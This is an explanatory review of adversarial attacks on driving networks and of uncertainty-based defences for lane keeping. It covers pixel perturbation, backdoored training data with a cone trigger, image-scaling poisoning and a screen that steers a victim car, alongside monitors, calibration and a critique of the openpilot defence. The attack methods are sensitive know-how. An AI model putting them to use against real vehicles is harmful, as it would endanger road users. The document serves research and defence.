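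The small effects add up because they all increase J. If g is the typical effect of one value and the image has N values, J increases by about ε · N · g. Random noise of the same size raises J at some pixels and lowers it at others, so J typically changes by only ε · √N · g. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels has about 393,000 values, so by this estimate FGSM has roughly 600 times the effect of random noise.

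The estimate assumes that J changes in proportion to the image, which holds only for very small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇J(x + δₖ)) )

Here δₖ is the total change after k steps, α is the step size, and Π limits each pixel's change to at most ε. Typical settings are 20 steps, α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range. PGD takes longer than FGSM but usually finds a more damaging change.

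For the University of Waterloo master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, Dinashi (2026) used both methods to find out which part of a lane-keeping system fails first. The system's first network marks the lane lines in the camera image, and its second computes a steering angle from the image and those lines. Dinashi attacked each network separately while the car drove in the CARLA simulator, so every steering error changed the next image.

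The steering network was much more vulnerable than the lane network. Attacks on it quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed far larger changes to do comparable damage. On recorded images, the attacks increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. The steering network is probably easier to attack because it outputs a single number, which an attacker can push directly, whereas fooling the lane network requires shifting a whole line convincingly. Checking only the lane lines in such a system would therefore leave the steering network unprotected.

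### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker can also tamper with a network before it reaches the car by planting a backdoor, a hidden rule that the network learns from manipulated training images. The network works normally until a particular object, the trigger, appears. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying on its side, close together near the edge of the neighbouring lane. Cones are common on roads, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the ordinary traffic datasets they checked.

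The simpler of their two methods adds the cones to some training images and labels the lane lines in the wrong place. This could succeed where a developer buys labels from an outside company and does not check them all. The second method survives inspection by exploiting the fact that developers shrink images before training. A shrinking program may give some of the original pixels far more weight than others, so an attacker who alters those pixels can make a small version that looks nothing like the large one. The attacker looks for an image s* that minimises

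‖s* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s*) − s₁‖

In this formula, s₀ is an ordinary picture of a right-hand bend, s₁ is a small picture of a left-hand bend with the two cones, and scale is the program that shrinks the pictures. A person checking s* sees a right-hand bend with correct labels. After shrinking, the network receives the left-hand bend with the cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend, and learns to reverse the bend's direction when the cones are present.

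The attack manipulated less than 3% of the training data and succeeded about 96% of the time across four lane detection networks. Han and colleagues also tested it on two real unmanned vehicles, one of them a development vehicle for Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. With real cones in place, a vehicle drove across its lane and hit a roadside bush. Neither vehicle was a passenger car with a commercial lane-keeping system.

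Backdoors are a particular problem for defences that detect unfamiliar images. A dirty road patch is unlikely to resemble anything in the training data, but the cones appeared there many times, and the network learned a definite response to them. It may therefore predict the wrong lane lines with low model uncertainty.

The attack would need changes to work on openpilot's current driving network, which does not learn from labelled lane lines. The amount of data is another obstacle, since three per cent of the video used to train comma.ai's world model would be 75,000 minutes, although a backdoor in such a different system might need a larger or smaller share.

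### Networks that plan a path without lane lines

Many newer driving networks compute a trajectory or a steering command directly from camera images. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, attacked three such networks with a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that works on every frame of a video, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. UniAda is designed to disturb steering and speed together, and it adjusts the weights of these two goals during the search for the pattern so that neither dominates.

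The attack changed each pixel value by at most 5 steps out of 255 in 14 short videos, half from a simulator and half from real roads. The average steering error was 29.2° for one network, 25.6° for the second and 3.54° for the third. The third network also receives images of how things move between frames, which the attack left unchanged, and this may have protected it. No car or simulator carried out the steering commands, so the results don't show whether a car would have left its lane.

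In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied planners that choose from a fixed list of possible trajectories. The network scores each candidate from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The list already contains dangerous trajectories, so an attacker only has to raise the score of one of them slightly above that of the safe one. Their attack, DERAIL, uses PGD to favour trajectories that rush forward, swing to the side or brake suddenly.

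The study tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, first by changing every pixel of the front camera image and then by adding a patch to the vehicles in view. The table shows how often the planned trajectory caused a collision or left the road, before and after each attack.

| Planner | Collision, pixel changes | Off road, pixel changes | Collision, patch | Off road, patch |
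|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 1.9% → 1.2% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 1.2% → 2.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 1.2% → 1.5% |

The off-road columns matter most for lane keeping. Pixel changes drove the planned path off the road in up to 60% of scenes, but the patch had little effect on how often this happened. The researchers inserted the patch into the images digitally and never made a physical one. The same patch had to work in every scene, whereas the pixel changes were new for each frame.

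GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether each candidate trajectory would hit something or leave the road, and include those predictions in the trajectory's score. This did not stop the attack. The predictions come from the same image features as the rest of the score, so a change to the image can corrupt both. None of the four planners uses a separate calculation to check the trajectory it chooses.

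Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried to divert a car to a different destination. In JackZebra, their attack, a vehicle with a large screen on its back drives about 12 m ahead of the victim. The attacker prepares five patterns for the screen, one each for steering the victim 18° left, 6° left, straight ahead, 6° right and 18° right. To make the patterns robust to changes in background and navigation data, the search for each one alternates between improving it and finding the changes that weaken it most.

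On the road, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim. The attacker's software calculates the steering correction that would bring the victim onto the attacker's route:

Δφ = −k₁ · l − k₂ · Δθ

Here l is the victim's sideways distance from that route, Δθ is the difference between its heading and the route's direction, and k₁ and k₂ are fixed weights. The screen then shows the pattern whose effect is closest to Δφ, so the attacker is in effect running its own lane-keeping controller, which steers the victim by changing what its camera sees.

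In CARLA, JackZebra brought the victim to within 6 m of the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of the two driving networks tested, SimLingo and TCP. When Wong and colleagues placed patches on the road, TCP's GPS rule kept it in its lane. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but unlike a fixed patch, JackZebra's screen stays in view and changes its pattern whenever the victim starts to return to its route.

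The physical test used only a small model car indoors, programmed to go straight, with a phone on another model car as the screen. The "left" pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5° to the left, and the "right" pattern 10° to 13° to the right, compared with about 1° without a pattern. In simulation, heavy rain and reflections from a low sun each made the attack fail, and an attack using a full-size screen outdoors would have to work in both conditions.

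These attacks limit defences based on lane lines, because trusting the lines less when confidence in them falls has no effect on a network that does not steer by them. A developer could run a separate lane detector and compare its lines with the planned trajectory. That might catch a path that leads off the road, if the altered image did not also fool the detector. It would be of little use against JackZebra, which can send a car straight on at an intersection where it should have turned left. The car would be on the wrong road but still within a proper lane, so only a comparison with its planned route would reveal the error.

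## How does a network estimate its own uncertainty, and does that foresee lane departures?

A neural network can output an estimate of its likely error along with each lane position or steering angle. In simulated drives, these estimates rose one to three seconds before most departures from the road. However, bad weather or faulty networks caused all of those departures, and an attack could leave the estimates low while the car follows a wrong path.

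### Learning data uncertainty from ordinary labels

Lane datasets record where each line really is, but not how uncertain a network should be about it. A different training loss gets round this problem. An ordinary network outputs a single number for each lane point, its sideways position μ, and training reduces the squared error (y − μ)², where y is the true position. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, add a second output, σ, and minimise

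L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Apart from a constant, L is the negative logarithm of the probability density at y for a Gaussian (bell) curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. Minimising L makes the true positions as probable as possible under the curves the network outputs.

A large σ shrinks the first term, which reduces the cost of a large error. It also increases the second term, so the network cannot lower its loss by outputting a huge σ for every image. Setting the derivative of L with respect to σ² to zero shows where the two effects balance:

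−(y − μ)² / (2σ⁴) + 1 / (2σ²) = 0, which gives σ² = (y − μ)²

The best variance for a single point is therefore its squared error. If the error is 0.10 m, L is −1.80 at σ = 0.10 m, −1.00 at 0.05 m and −1.48 at 0.20 m. The network has no access to the true position in a new image, so it cannot output the exact error. It learns the average squared error on similar training images. If its predicted positions are often wrong where glare hides the paint, it learns to output a large σ for glare.

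Kendall and Gal point out that this requires no "uncertainty labels", only the true positions. They make the network output log σ² instead of σ², which avoids division by zero and keeps the variance positive. The loss also gives less weight to images with a large σ, so noisy or mislabelled examples affect training less.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, explain why exaggerating or understating σ raises the expected loss. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one. But a single bell curve cannot always match it. At roadworks with old and new markings, the line may be in one of two places, and the curve can only cover both by spreading over the gap between them.

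openpilot 0.7.0 already output such a spread for each lane point. The difficulty is that σ comes from the same network as the position. Training ties σ to the typical error on images like those in the training data, and nothing fixes its value for an image unlike any of them. Kendall and Gal accordingly warn that data uncertainty alone cannot identify such images.

### Model uncertainty from repeated answers

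Many different sets of weights would fit the same training images about equally well. Networks with these weights should give similar answers on a familiar road, because the training data constrained them all in the same way. On an unfamiliar road, their answers can differ more, and the size of the disagreement serves as a measure of model uncertainty. An exact calculation would average over every plausible set of weights, which is impossible for a large network, so practical methods compare a small sample.

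Monte Carlo dropout takes this sample from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to rely on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout approximates the exact calculation, and proposed leaving it on. The network then processes the same image T times, with different units off each time, and produces T positions μ₁ to μ_T. If μ̄ is their mean, the model uncertainty is

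σ²_model = (1/T) Σ (μ_t − μ̄)²

Gal and Ghahramani tested this on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii. They had the network extrapolate far beyond the period covered by its training data. With dropout off, it predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. Turning dropout on did not correct the value, but the wide spread of predictions was a sign that it was unreliable.

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, five by default in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' recipe. The networks have the same design and learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and receive the training images in a different order. Each outputs its own μ and σ. Training each network on its own random sample of the data made the results worse, since such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, ensembles matched or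 beat Monte Carlo dropout, plausibly because ensemble members share no weights, while dropout passes share most of theirs.

The recipe also has an optional step that trains each network on images altered with FGSM, the one-step attack on every pixel. This step changes each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. A dirty road patch changes pixels by up to about 20% of that range, so the training does little to prepare the networks for such a patch.

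### Adding the variances

When each pass or ensemble member outputs its own μ_t and σ_t, the overall prediction is a mixture of T bell curves. The variance of a mixture is the variance of the centres plus the average variance of the curves:

σ²_total = (1/T) Σ (μ_t − μ̄)² + (1/T) Σ σ_t²

The first term is model uncertainty and the second is data uncertainty. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this sum to every lane point in openpilot.

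Suppose that five dropout passes put a point on the right-hand line at 1.70, 1.82, 1.75, 1.95 and 1.78 m from the car's centre, and that the data uncertainty is 0.10 m. The mean is 1.80 m. The differences from the mean are −0.10, 0.02, −0.05, 0.15 and −0.02 m, so

σ²_model = (0.0100 + 0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0004) / 5 = 0.00716 m²

The model uncertainty is the square root of the variance between passes, 0.00716 m², or about 0.085 m. Adding the image-noise variance of 0.01 m² gives a total variance of 0.01716 m² and a total uncertainty of about 0.13 m. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.185 m, which is too high because image noise and disagreement between passes partly cancel out.

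The fourth pass, at 1.95 m, contributes almost two thirds of the disagreement. Without it, the model uncertainty would be only 0.044 m, so an estimate from five passes is rough.

An attack could escape notice by shifting every answer equally. If a pattern on the road moved all five answers half a metre to the right, the mean would be 2.30 m, but the model uncertainty would still be 0.085 m, because the formula measures only how much the answers disagree. An attack raises the uncertainty estimate only if it affects the passes unequally or increases σ.

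### How a confidence score differs

According to Jiao and colleagues, openpilot's confidence score comes from a classifier trained to predict whether the lane line is correct. Unlike the uncertainties above, the score is not in metres. A score of 0.4 suggests that the line is probably wrong, but the error could be five centimetres or a metre. They found that the score dropped as the car approached a dirty road patch, which makes it useful as an alarm, but it did not measure how strongly the attack had affected the lines.

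The score also comes from a single pass, so it doesn't measure disagreement between passes. Gal and Ghahramani explain how this can make a classifier badly overconfident. Its last step converts an unbounded number into a probability. Far from the training data, the network may extrapolate a trend to a very large number, which becomes a probability close to 1. A high score on an unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence that the line is in the right place.

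### Setting an alarm from normal driving

If a network's uncertainty rises before the car leaves the road, a monitor can raise an alarm when that uncertainty passes a threshold. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) reported preliminary signs of such a rise, with significant changes in uncertainty up to five seconds before simulated crashes. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) is the most detailed test since then.

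They used DAVE-2, a small network from NVIDIA that computes a steering angle directly from a camera image. In the Udacity driving simulator, it drove laps of a track at a constant 30 mph. The uncertainty in this study therefore concerns the steering angle, not lane points. The networks were trained to minimise squared error and output no σ, so the monitor used only the variance between passes or ensemble members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found on a toy problem that relying on variance alone gives poorer uncertainty estimates than also training the networks to output σ, so the full method might have done better.

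Failures are too rare and too varied to supply a threshold, so Grewal and colleagues set it from normal driving. They recorded the uncertainty while a sound network drove in sunshine, divided the recording into short windows and kept the highest value in each. They then fitted a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities that has a long upper tail and that two numbers define, the shape κ and the scale θ. If F is the share of this distribution below a given value, the threshold h is the solution of

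F(h; κ, θ) = γ

Here γ is the share of normal windows that should stay below the threshold. The researchers tried values from 0.95 to 0.99999. With one-second windows, γ = 0.95 would produce a false alarm about every 20 seconds of normal driving, too often for drivers to tolerate. At 0.999, the interval is about 17 minutes. Ensembles did best at 0.999 and Monte Carlo dropout at 0.99.

This method needs no examples of failure, but the fitted curve must be accurate in its extreme tail. Only a few sunny runs were available for the fit, and they contain few windows as unusual as one in a thousand. The normal driving used for the fit must also resemble later driving, or the actual false alarm rate may differ from the intended one. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, one type of monitor with a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 26.5%.

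### How well the alarms foresaw departures

Grewal and colleagues trained the networks on more than 32,000 images, all from sunny driving, and tested the monitors on 265 cases in which the car left the track. None of these failures came from an attack. Some happened during 21 laps in extreme conditions such as darkness, heavy weather or both, and others during 30 laps in moderate rain, fog or snow. The rest happened when deliberately damaged networks drove in sunshine.

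The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted one, two and three seconds ahead, averaged over the three groups. The last column gives the average share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
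| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

An ensemble of five networks predicted about as many failures as one of fifty. The larger ensemble's main benefit was fewer false alarms. Raising the number of Monte Carlo dropout passes from 32 to 64 or 128 brought no improvement, and most of the alarms were false in all three cases.

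The paper's abstract says that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". That holds for the ensemble of 50 in extreme weather, but only 42% of alarms from the ensembles of 5 and 10 were correct there. The headline measure hides much of this difference. It is the F₃ score, which combines the share of correct alarms P and the share of predicted failures R:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

F₃ weights missed failures much more heavily than false alarms. With P = 0.42 and R = 1, F₃ is 0.88, although more than half of the alarms are false. This weighting makes sense if a missed failure means a crash and a false alarm does no harm. In a real car, false alarms are also harmful, because drivers may learn to ignore them.

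The warnings came earliest in extreme weather, where ensembles of every size predicted all failures three seconds ahead. In moderate weather, the ensemble of five predicted only 70% of failures that early. We would expect this pattern from model uncertainty, since darkness and snow differ most from the sunny training images. The pattern is less encouraging for detecting a dirty road patch, which changes only part of an otherwise ordinary scene.

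Bad weather and a dirty road patch also differ in timing. Bad weather affects the images long before the car leaves the road, while a patch starts to steer the car less than a second before the departure. Two seconds earlier, at 45 mph, the patch is still almost 50 m away, so an alarm would have to come from a patch that looks small and faint and has not yet affected the steering.

### Comparison with SelfOracle and ThirdEye

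SelfOracle raises an alarm when a second network, an autoencoder, cannot reproduce the camera image well, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. ThirdEye checks for unusual attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the driving network. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) reported that their monitor, SelfOracle, predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) reported that their monitor predicted 98%, up to three seconds ahead.

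In Grewal and colleagues' tests, SelfOracle predicted 79% of failures on average and ThirdEye 88%. These figures are not directly comparable with those originally reported, partly because Grewal and colleagues adjusted the window length to each simulation's actual frame rate. Overall, ensembles outperformed both monitors by a statistically significant margin, but Monte Carlo dropout was not significantly better than SelfOracle.

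In extreme weather, SelfOracle gave fewer false alarms than the small ensembles, and 72% of its alarms were correct. It was weaker on damaged networks, predicting only 57% of their failures. This is unsurprising, because the images were sunny and familiar and SelfOracle does not examine the network that was damaged.

The comparison probably overstates how well all the monitors perform. Grewal and colleagues compared thresholds for each monitor on the same failures and reported the best one, and they selected the best ensembles and dropout settings in a similar way. A manufacturer would have to choose these settings before knowing which failures would occur. The researchers also had to retrain DAVE-2 for the uncertainty methods, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye monitored the networks from the earlier studies.

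Small ensembles take the least computing time. On a desktop processor without a graphics card, the ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128, and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than a small ensemble. The ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 GB of memory, compared with 7.3 GB for ThirdEye and 27.6 GB for SelfOracle.

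Most of these monitors would keep up with openpilot's rate of one frame every 50 milliseconds. But a single DAVE-2 network takes up only about 4.7 MB. An ensemble multiplies the memory and computation its base network needs, so five copies of a modern driving network would demand much more of a device on the windscreen than five copies of DAVE-2.

### When uncertainty and error come apart

A monitor of this kind relies on the network making mistakes when it is uncertain and not when it is certain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a search program to generate exceptions, in which the network was either uncertain but correct or certain but wrong. They tested Monte Carlo dropout monitors with three settings in seven simulations. The monitors did well on the original cases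 and considerably worse on the generated ones. The uncertain but correct cases alone lowered the F₃ score by 18 points out of 100.

A network that is uncertain while driving correctly causes false alarms, but if it is confident and wrong, the car leaves the road without warning. An attacker wants the second outcome, and Wu and colleagues showed that a search can find cases of it even without a physical attack.

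Other recent evidence suggests that uncertainty is better at ranking situations by difficulty than at predicting individual failures. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives in traffic by their Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the lowest tenth to 14.96% in the highest, but an alarm for every drive in the highest tenth would still have been false 85% of the time.

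### Calibration

A ranking is enough to trigger an alarm, but if the car uses an uncertainty of 0.13 m as a distance, for example to decide how far to stay from a line, the number also has to be realistic. For the lane point at 1.80 m, a bell curve with this spread has a 90% interval of 1.80 ± 0.22 m. The estimate is calibrated if, over many points, 90% of the true positions lie inside their 90% intervals, and likewise for every other percentage.

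Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, express this as a condition on N predictions:

(number of cases with y_n ≤ F_n⁻¹(p)) / N → p as N grows, for every p between 0 and 1

F_n⁻¹(p) is the position below which a share p of the probability lies in prediction n. In one example, most of the true values fell outside a network's 90% intervals.

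Ensembles can be overconfident too. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. Nine of them had almost the same average error on new cases, about 2.5%. Their combined predictions were accurate, but the uncertainty intervals calculated from their disagreement were far too narrow. Networks with the same design and training data can evidently make similar mistakes, and averaging their predictions does not reveal the mistakes they share.

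Kuleshov and colleagues correct miscalibration after training, using a separate set of labelled examples. They count how many true values fall below each predicted percentile and fit a rising curve to the counts. If only 80 of 100 true positions fall below the predicted 95th percentile, the correction relabels that point as the 80th percentile and places the 95th further out. The method works with any network and does not change the network's predicted position.

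An uncertainty estimate needs more than calibration to be useful. A network that gave every lane point the same wide interval could be perfectly calibrated on average and still give no warning of a difficult stretch. The intervals also have to be narrow where the network is reliable and wide where it is not, which Kuleshov and colleagues call sharpness.

### Why calibration carries no guarantee under attack

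The correction by Kuleshov and colleagues can guarantee calibration only with enough data and only if new cases come from the same distribution as the examples used to fit it. An attacker breaks the second condition by searching for images on which the network is wrong. Suppose an attack affects one camera frame in 100,000 and the 90% interval misses the true line in every attacked frame. If exactly 90% of the other intervals contain the true line, the overall share is still 89.9991%. An average over ordinary driving would not reveal the problem, however many kilometres the test covered.

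Calibration often fails under much milder changes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on a range of altered data and found that corrections made after training were inadequate. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, concludes from such results that confidence no longer indicates accuracy when the data differ severely from the training set.

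Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as images from a different hospital scanner or a different region. Combining networks into ensembles remained one of the most effective ways to improve calibration on the changed data. However, gains on the changed data often came with worse calibration on ordinary data. A car maker could therefore get better estimates in rare conditions but less reliable ones in everyday traffic. The networks sorted images into categories, so the results may not apply to estimates of lane position.

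An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) altered images so that a classifier's confidence scores became unreliable while its accuracy stayed the same. This worked even on classifiers trained to resist attacks on their accuracy. The study derives an upper limit on how much such changes can worsen calibration, and *CalCErt* (2026) does the same for medical images. Both limits apply to classifiers. *CalCErt* also assumes a cap on the total size of the change to the image, whereas a road patch can fill much of the camera's view of the lane.

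## Can uncertainty estimates keep an attacked car in its lane?

In simulation, a defence by Jiao and colleagues reduced the sideways drift caused by a dirty road patch by 55% to 91%, enough to keep the car in a highway lane. When openpilot's confidence scores fall, the defence brakes and uses uncertainty estimates to plan a more cautious path. The tests did not measure how often it would respond this way on a road without a patch. The published algorithms also contain errors, one of which can steer the car towards a lane line.

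### Confidence falls before the car reaches the patch

The defence came from a simulator experiment in which Liang and colleagues recorded what each part of openpilot computed during an attack. The patch began 40 m along the road, and the confidence scores of both lane lines dropped sharply when the car was at about 30 m, before it began to veer. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the speed in the later tests, those 10 m give about half a second of warning. The scores stayed fairly steady in drives without a patch or with one too weak to have an effect.

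openpilot had no rule that treated such a drop as a warning. Its planner simply shifted weight from the lane lines to the predicted path, as it would on a road with faint paint. Here, however, the patch had bent all three curves to the left. The planner replaced two bent lines with a bent path, and the controller followed it.

The attack still pushed the car out of its lane when the pattern covered only 30% of the patch. At 10% coverage, the car stayed in its lane but drove less steadily.

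Liang and colleagues suggested four remedies: estimating the network's uncertainty, adapting the planner and controller to that uncertainty, reusing reliable results from recent frames, and using other sensors such as lidar or GPS. The same group then built a defence from the first three. Because this defence uses no other sensors, it has to find a safe path from the images that the attacker has altered.

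### When the defence switches on

Jiao and colleagues combine the confidence scores of the left line, l, and the right line, r, into one number:

C = l + r − l × r

If the two scores were independent probabilities, C would be the probability that at least one line is correct. Two scores of 0.9 give 0.99, and scores of 0.20 and 0.25 give 0.40. The defence switches on when C falls below a threshold, but the paper does not give the threshold's value.

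One high score is enough to keep C high. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, C is 0.91, so a patch that corrupted only one line would probably not trigger the defence. With a threshold of 0.5, two equal scores would both have to fall below 0.29 to trigger it. Combining the scores this way makes false alarms rarer on roads where one line has worn away, but also means the defence relies on the attack disturbing both lines.

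Once C is below the threshold, the defence runs Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, switching off a random 20% of the units in each. It combines the result with openpilot's own data uncertainty to get a total uncertainty σ for each lane point.

The whole calculation runs at about 20 frames per second, which only just matches openpilot's camera rate. The paper does not name the computer used, so it is unclear whether a device on the windscreen could run the calculation that fast.

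The two kinds of uncertainty were usually similar in size. Both rose as the car approached the patch, and within each frame both increased with distance.

### Narrowing the lane

The defence then moves each lane line inward by one standard deviation. If positions to the left are positive and μ is the detected position of a point, the new bounds are

left bound = μ − σ
right bound = μ + σ

A left line at 1.80 m with an uncertainty of 0.13 m has a bound at 1.67 m. The software fits a smooth curve through the bounds on each side, giving more weight to points with low data uncertainty, which are mostly the nearby ones. Because σ grows with distance, the two curves converge and usually cross. They enclose a roughly triangular area in front of the car, which the defence treats as safe.

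One standard deviation is a modest margin. Even with perfectly calibrated bell curves, the true line would lie further inward than the bound at about 16% of points. The margin must also exceed the error the attack causes. If a patch moves the left line outward by 0.40 m and σ is 0.13 m, the bound is still 0.27 m outside the real line.

### A path from sample numbers

To get from two bounds to one path, the defence adds up the uncertainties along each line, giving the sums S_left and S_right. It then computes

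w_left = S_right / (S_left + S_right)
w_right = S_left / (S_left + S_right)
weighted path = w_left × left bound + w_right × right bound
desired path = (1 − C) × weighted path + C × openpilot's path

The less certain lane line gets the smaller weight. The lower the confidence C, the more the car follows the weighted path instead of openpilot's own path.

Suppose a car is in the centre of a straight lane 3.6 m wide. The real lines are at +1.80 m and −1.80 m, and the correct path is at 0. At some distance ahead, a patch shifts both detected lines 0.40 m to the left, to +2.20 m and −1.40 m, and bends the predicted path to +0.90 m. The confidence scores are 0.20 and 0.25, so C is 0.40. If openpilot also gives the lane lines a weight of 0.40, its own path is at

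0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.70 m to the left

Now let the uncertainty be 0.30 m all along the left line and 0.10 m all along the right. The bounds are at 2.20 − 0.30 = 1.90 m and −1.40 + 0.10 = −1.30 m. The weights are 0.25 for the left and 0.75 for the right, which gives

weighted path = 0.25 × 1.90 + 0.75 × (−1.30) = −0.50 m
desired path = 0.60 × (−0.50) + 0.40 × 0.70 = −0.02 m

The result is almost exactly the correct path, but only because the left line happened to be the less certain one. The table shows the same calculation with other uncertainties and everything else unchanged, including openpilot's own path at +0.70 m.

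| Uncertainty, left and right | Left bound | Right bound | Weighted path | Desired path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m, 0.10 m | +1.90 m | −1.30 m | −0.50 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.20 m, 0.20 m | +2.00 m | −1.20 m | +0.40 m | +0.52 m |
| 0.10 m, 0.30 m | +2.10 m | −1.10 m | +1.30 m | +1.06 m |

With equal uncertainties, the inward margins cancel and the weighted path keeps the full 0.40 m error. The car still does slightly better than before, because it relies less on the badly bent predicted path. If the right line is less certain than the left, the defence makes the attack's effect worse.

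The problem lies in the weights. Giving less weight to the less certain value is a good way to combine two estimates of the same quantity. The two lane lines, however, are on opposite sides of the car, so this weighting moves the path towards the more certain line. It does so even without an attack. If both lines are detected correctly at a distance h from the centre, the weighted path is at

h × (σ_right − σ_left) / (σ_right + σ_left)

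With h = 1.80 m and uncertainties of 0.30 m on the left and 0.10 m on the right, the car shifts 0.90 m to the right. A Toyota RAV4 touches the line after a shift of 0.735 m.

A small change would remove this bias. The software could first shift each line inward by half the lane width to estimate the lane centre, and then weight the two estimates. In the example without an attack, both estimates would be at 0, so the weights could not move the path.

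In the published tests, the defended car stayed fairly close to the centre, so either the uncertainties on the two sides were similar or the software that produced the results differed from the printed formulas.

### A memory of seven frames

The defence also stores the results of the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds. When C is below the threshold, the car steers by the stored lane lines with the highest confidence. If glare spoils two frames, for example, the car can steer by the lines from just before the glare.

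Crossing a patch takes much longer than the memory lasts. Jiao and colleagues show the drop in confidence in a drive over a 96 m patch. At 20 m/s, the car takes 4.8 seconds to cross it, almost 14 times as long.

If confidence falls 10 m before the patch and stays low, the memory contains only low-confidence frames after 0.3 seconds. By then, the car has driven 6 m and is still 4 m from the patch. For the rest of the attack, even the best of the seven frames in memory is suspect.

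Stored lines also become outdated. They show where the lane was relative to the car up to a third of a second earlier, and the paper describes no correction for the car's movement since then. If the car has turned by 1°, the stored lines are about half a metre off 30 m ahead. A longer memory would therefore need a separate measurement of how the car has moved.

### A controller that avoids the bounds

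The defence also changes the cost that openpilot's model predictive control minimises. For each step of the planned drive, the new cost uses the squares of these six quantities:

p_d − y,  e^−(p_l − y),  e^(p_r − y),  ε_h,  ε_a,  u²

Here y is the car's planned sideways position. The desired path is at p_d, the left bound at p_l and the right bound at p_r. The errors in heading and turning rate are ε_h and ε_a, and u² penalises sharp steering. Fixed weights set how much each quantity counts.

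The two exponential terms are small in the middle of the lane and grow towards the edges. The term for the left bound is 0.19 when the car is 1.67 m from it, 0.61 at 0.5 m and 1 at the bound. If the car is 0.3 m beyond the bound, the term is 1.35. The term increases smoothly at the bound, so the car can still cross it if the other terms outweigh this one. The paper sets hard limits only on the car's motion, such as a maximum steering angle of 50°.

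If both sides have equal weight, the sum of the exponential terms is smallest midway between the bounds. The terms therefore pull the car back when the weighted path leads too close to one line, which may be another reason why the faulty weights did little harm in the tests. But if a patch shifts both bounds by 0.40 m, the midpoint shifts by the same amount.

### Braking

Uncertainty about distant points is often large even in normal driving, so Jiao and colleagues argue that a car should slow down when it cannot reliably detect the road ahead. While confidence is below the threshold, the defence lowers the target speed in every frame:

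v_target = max(v − a_max × Δt, v_min)

Here v is the current speed, a_max the strongest deceleration, Δt the time between frames and v_min a minimum speed. The paper does not give values for a_max or v_min.

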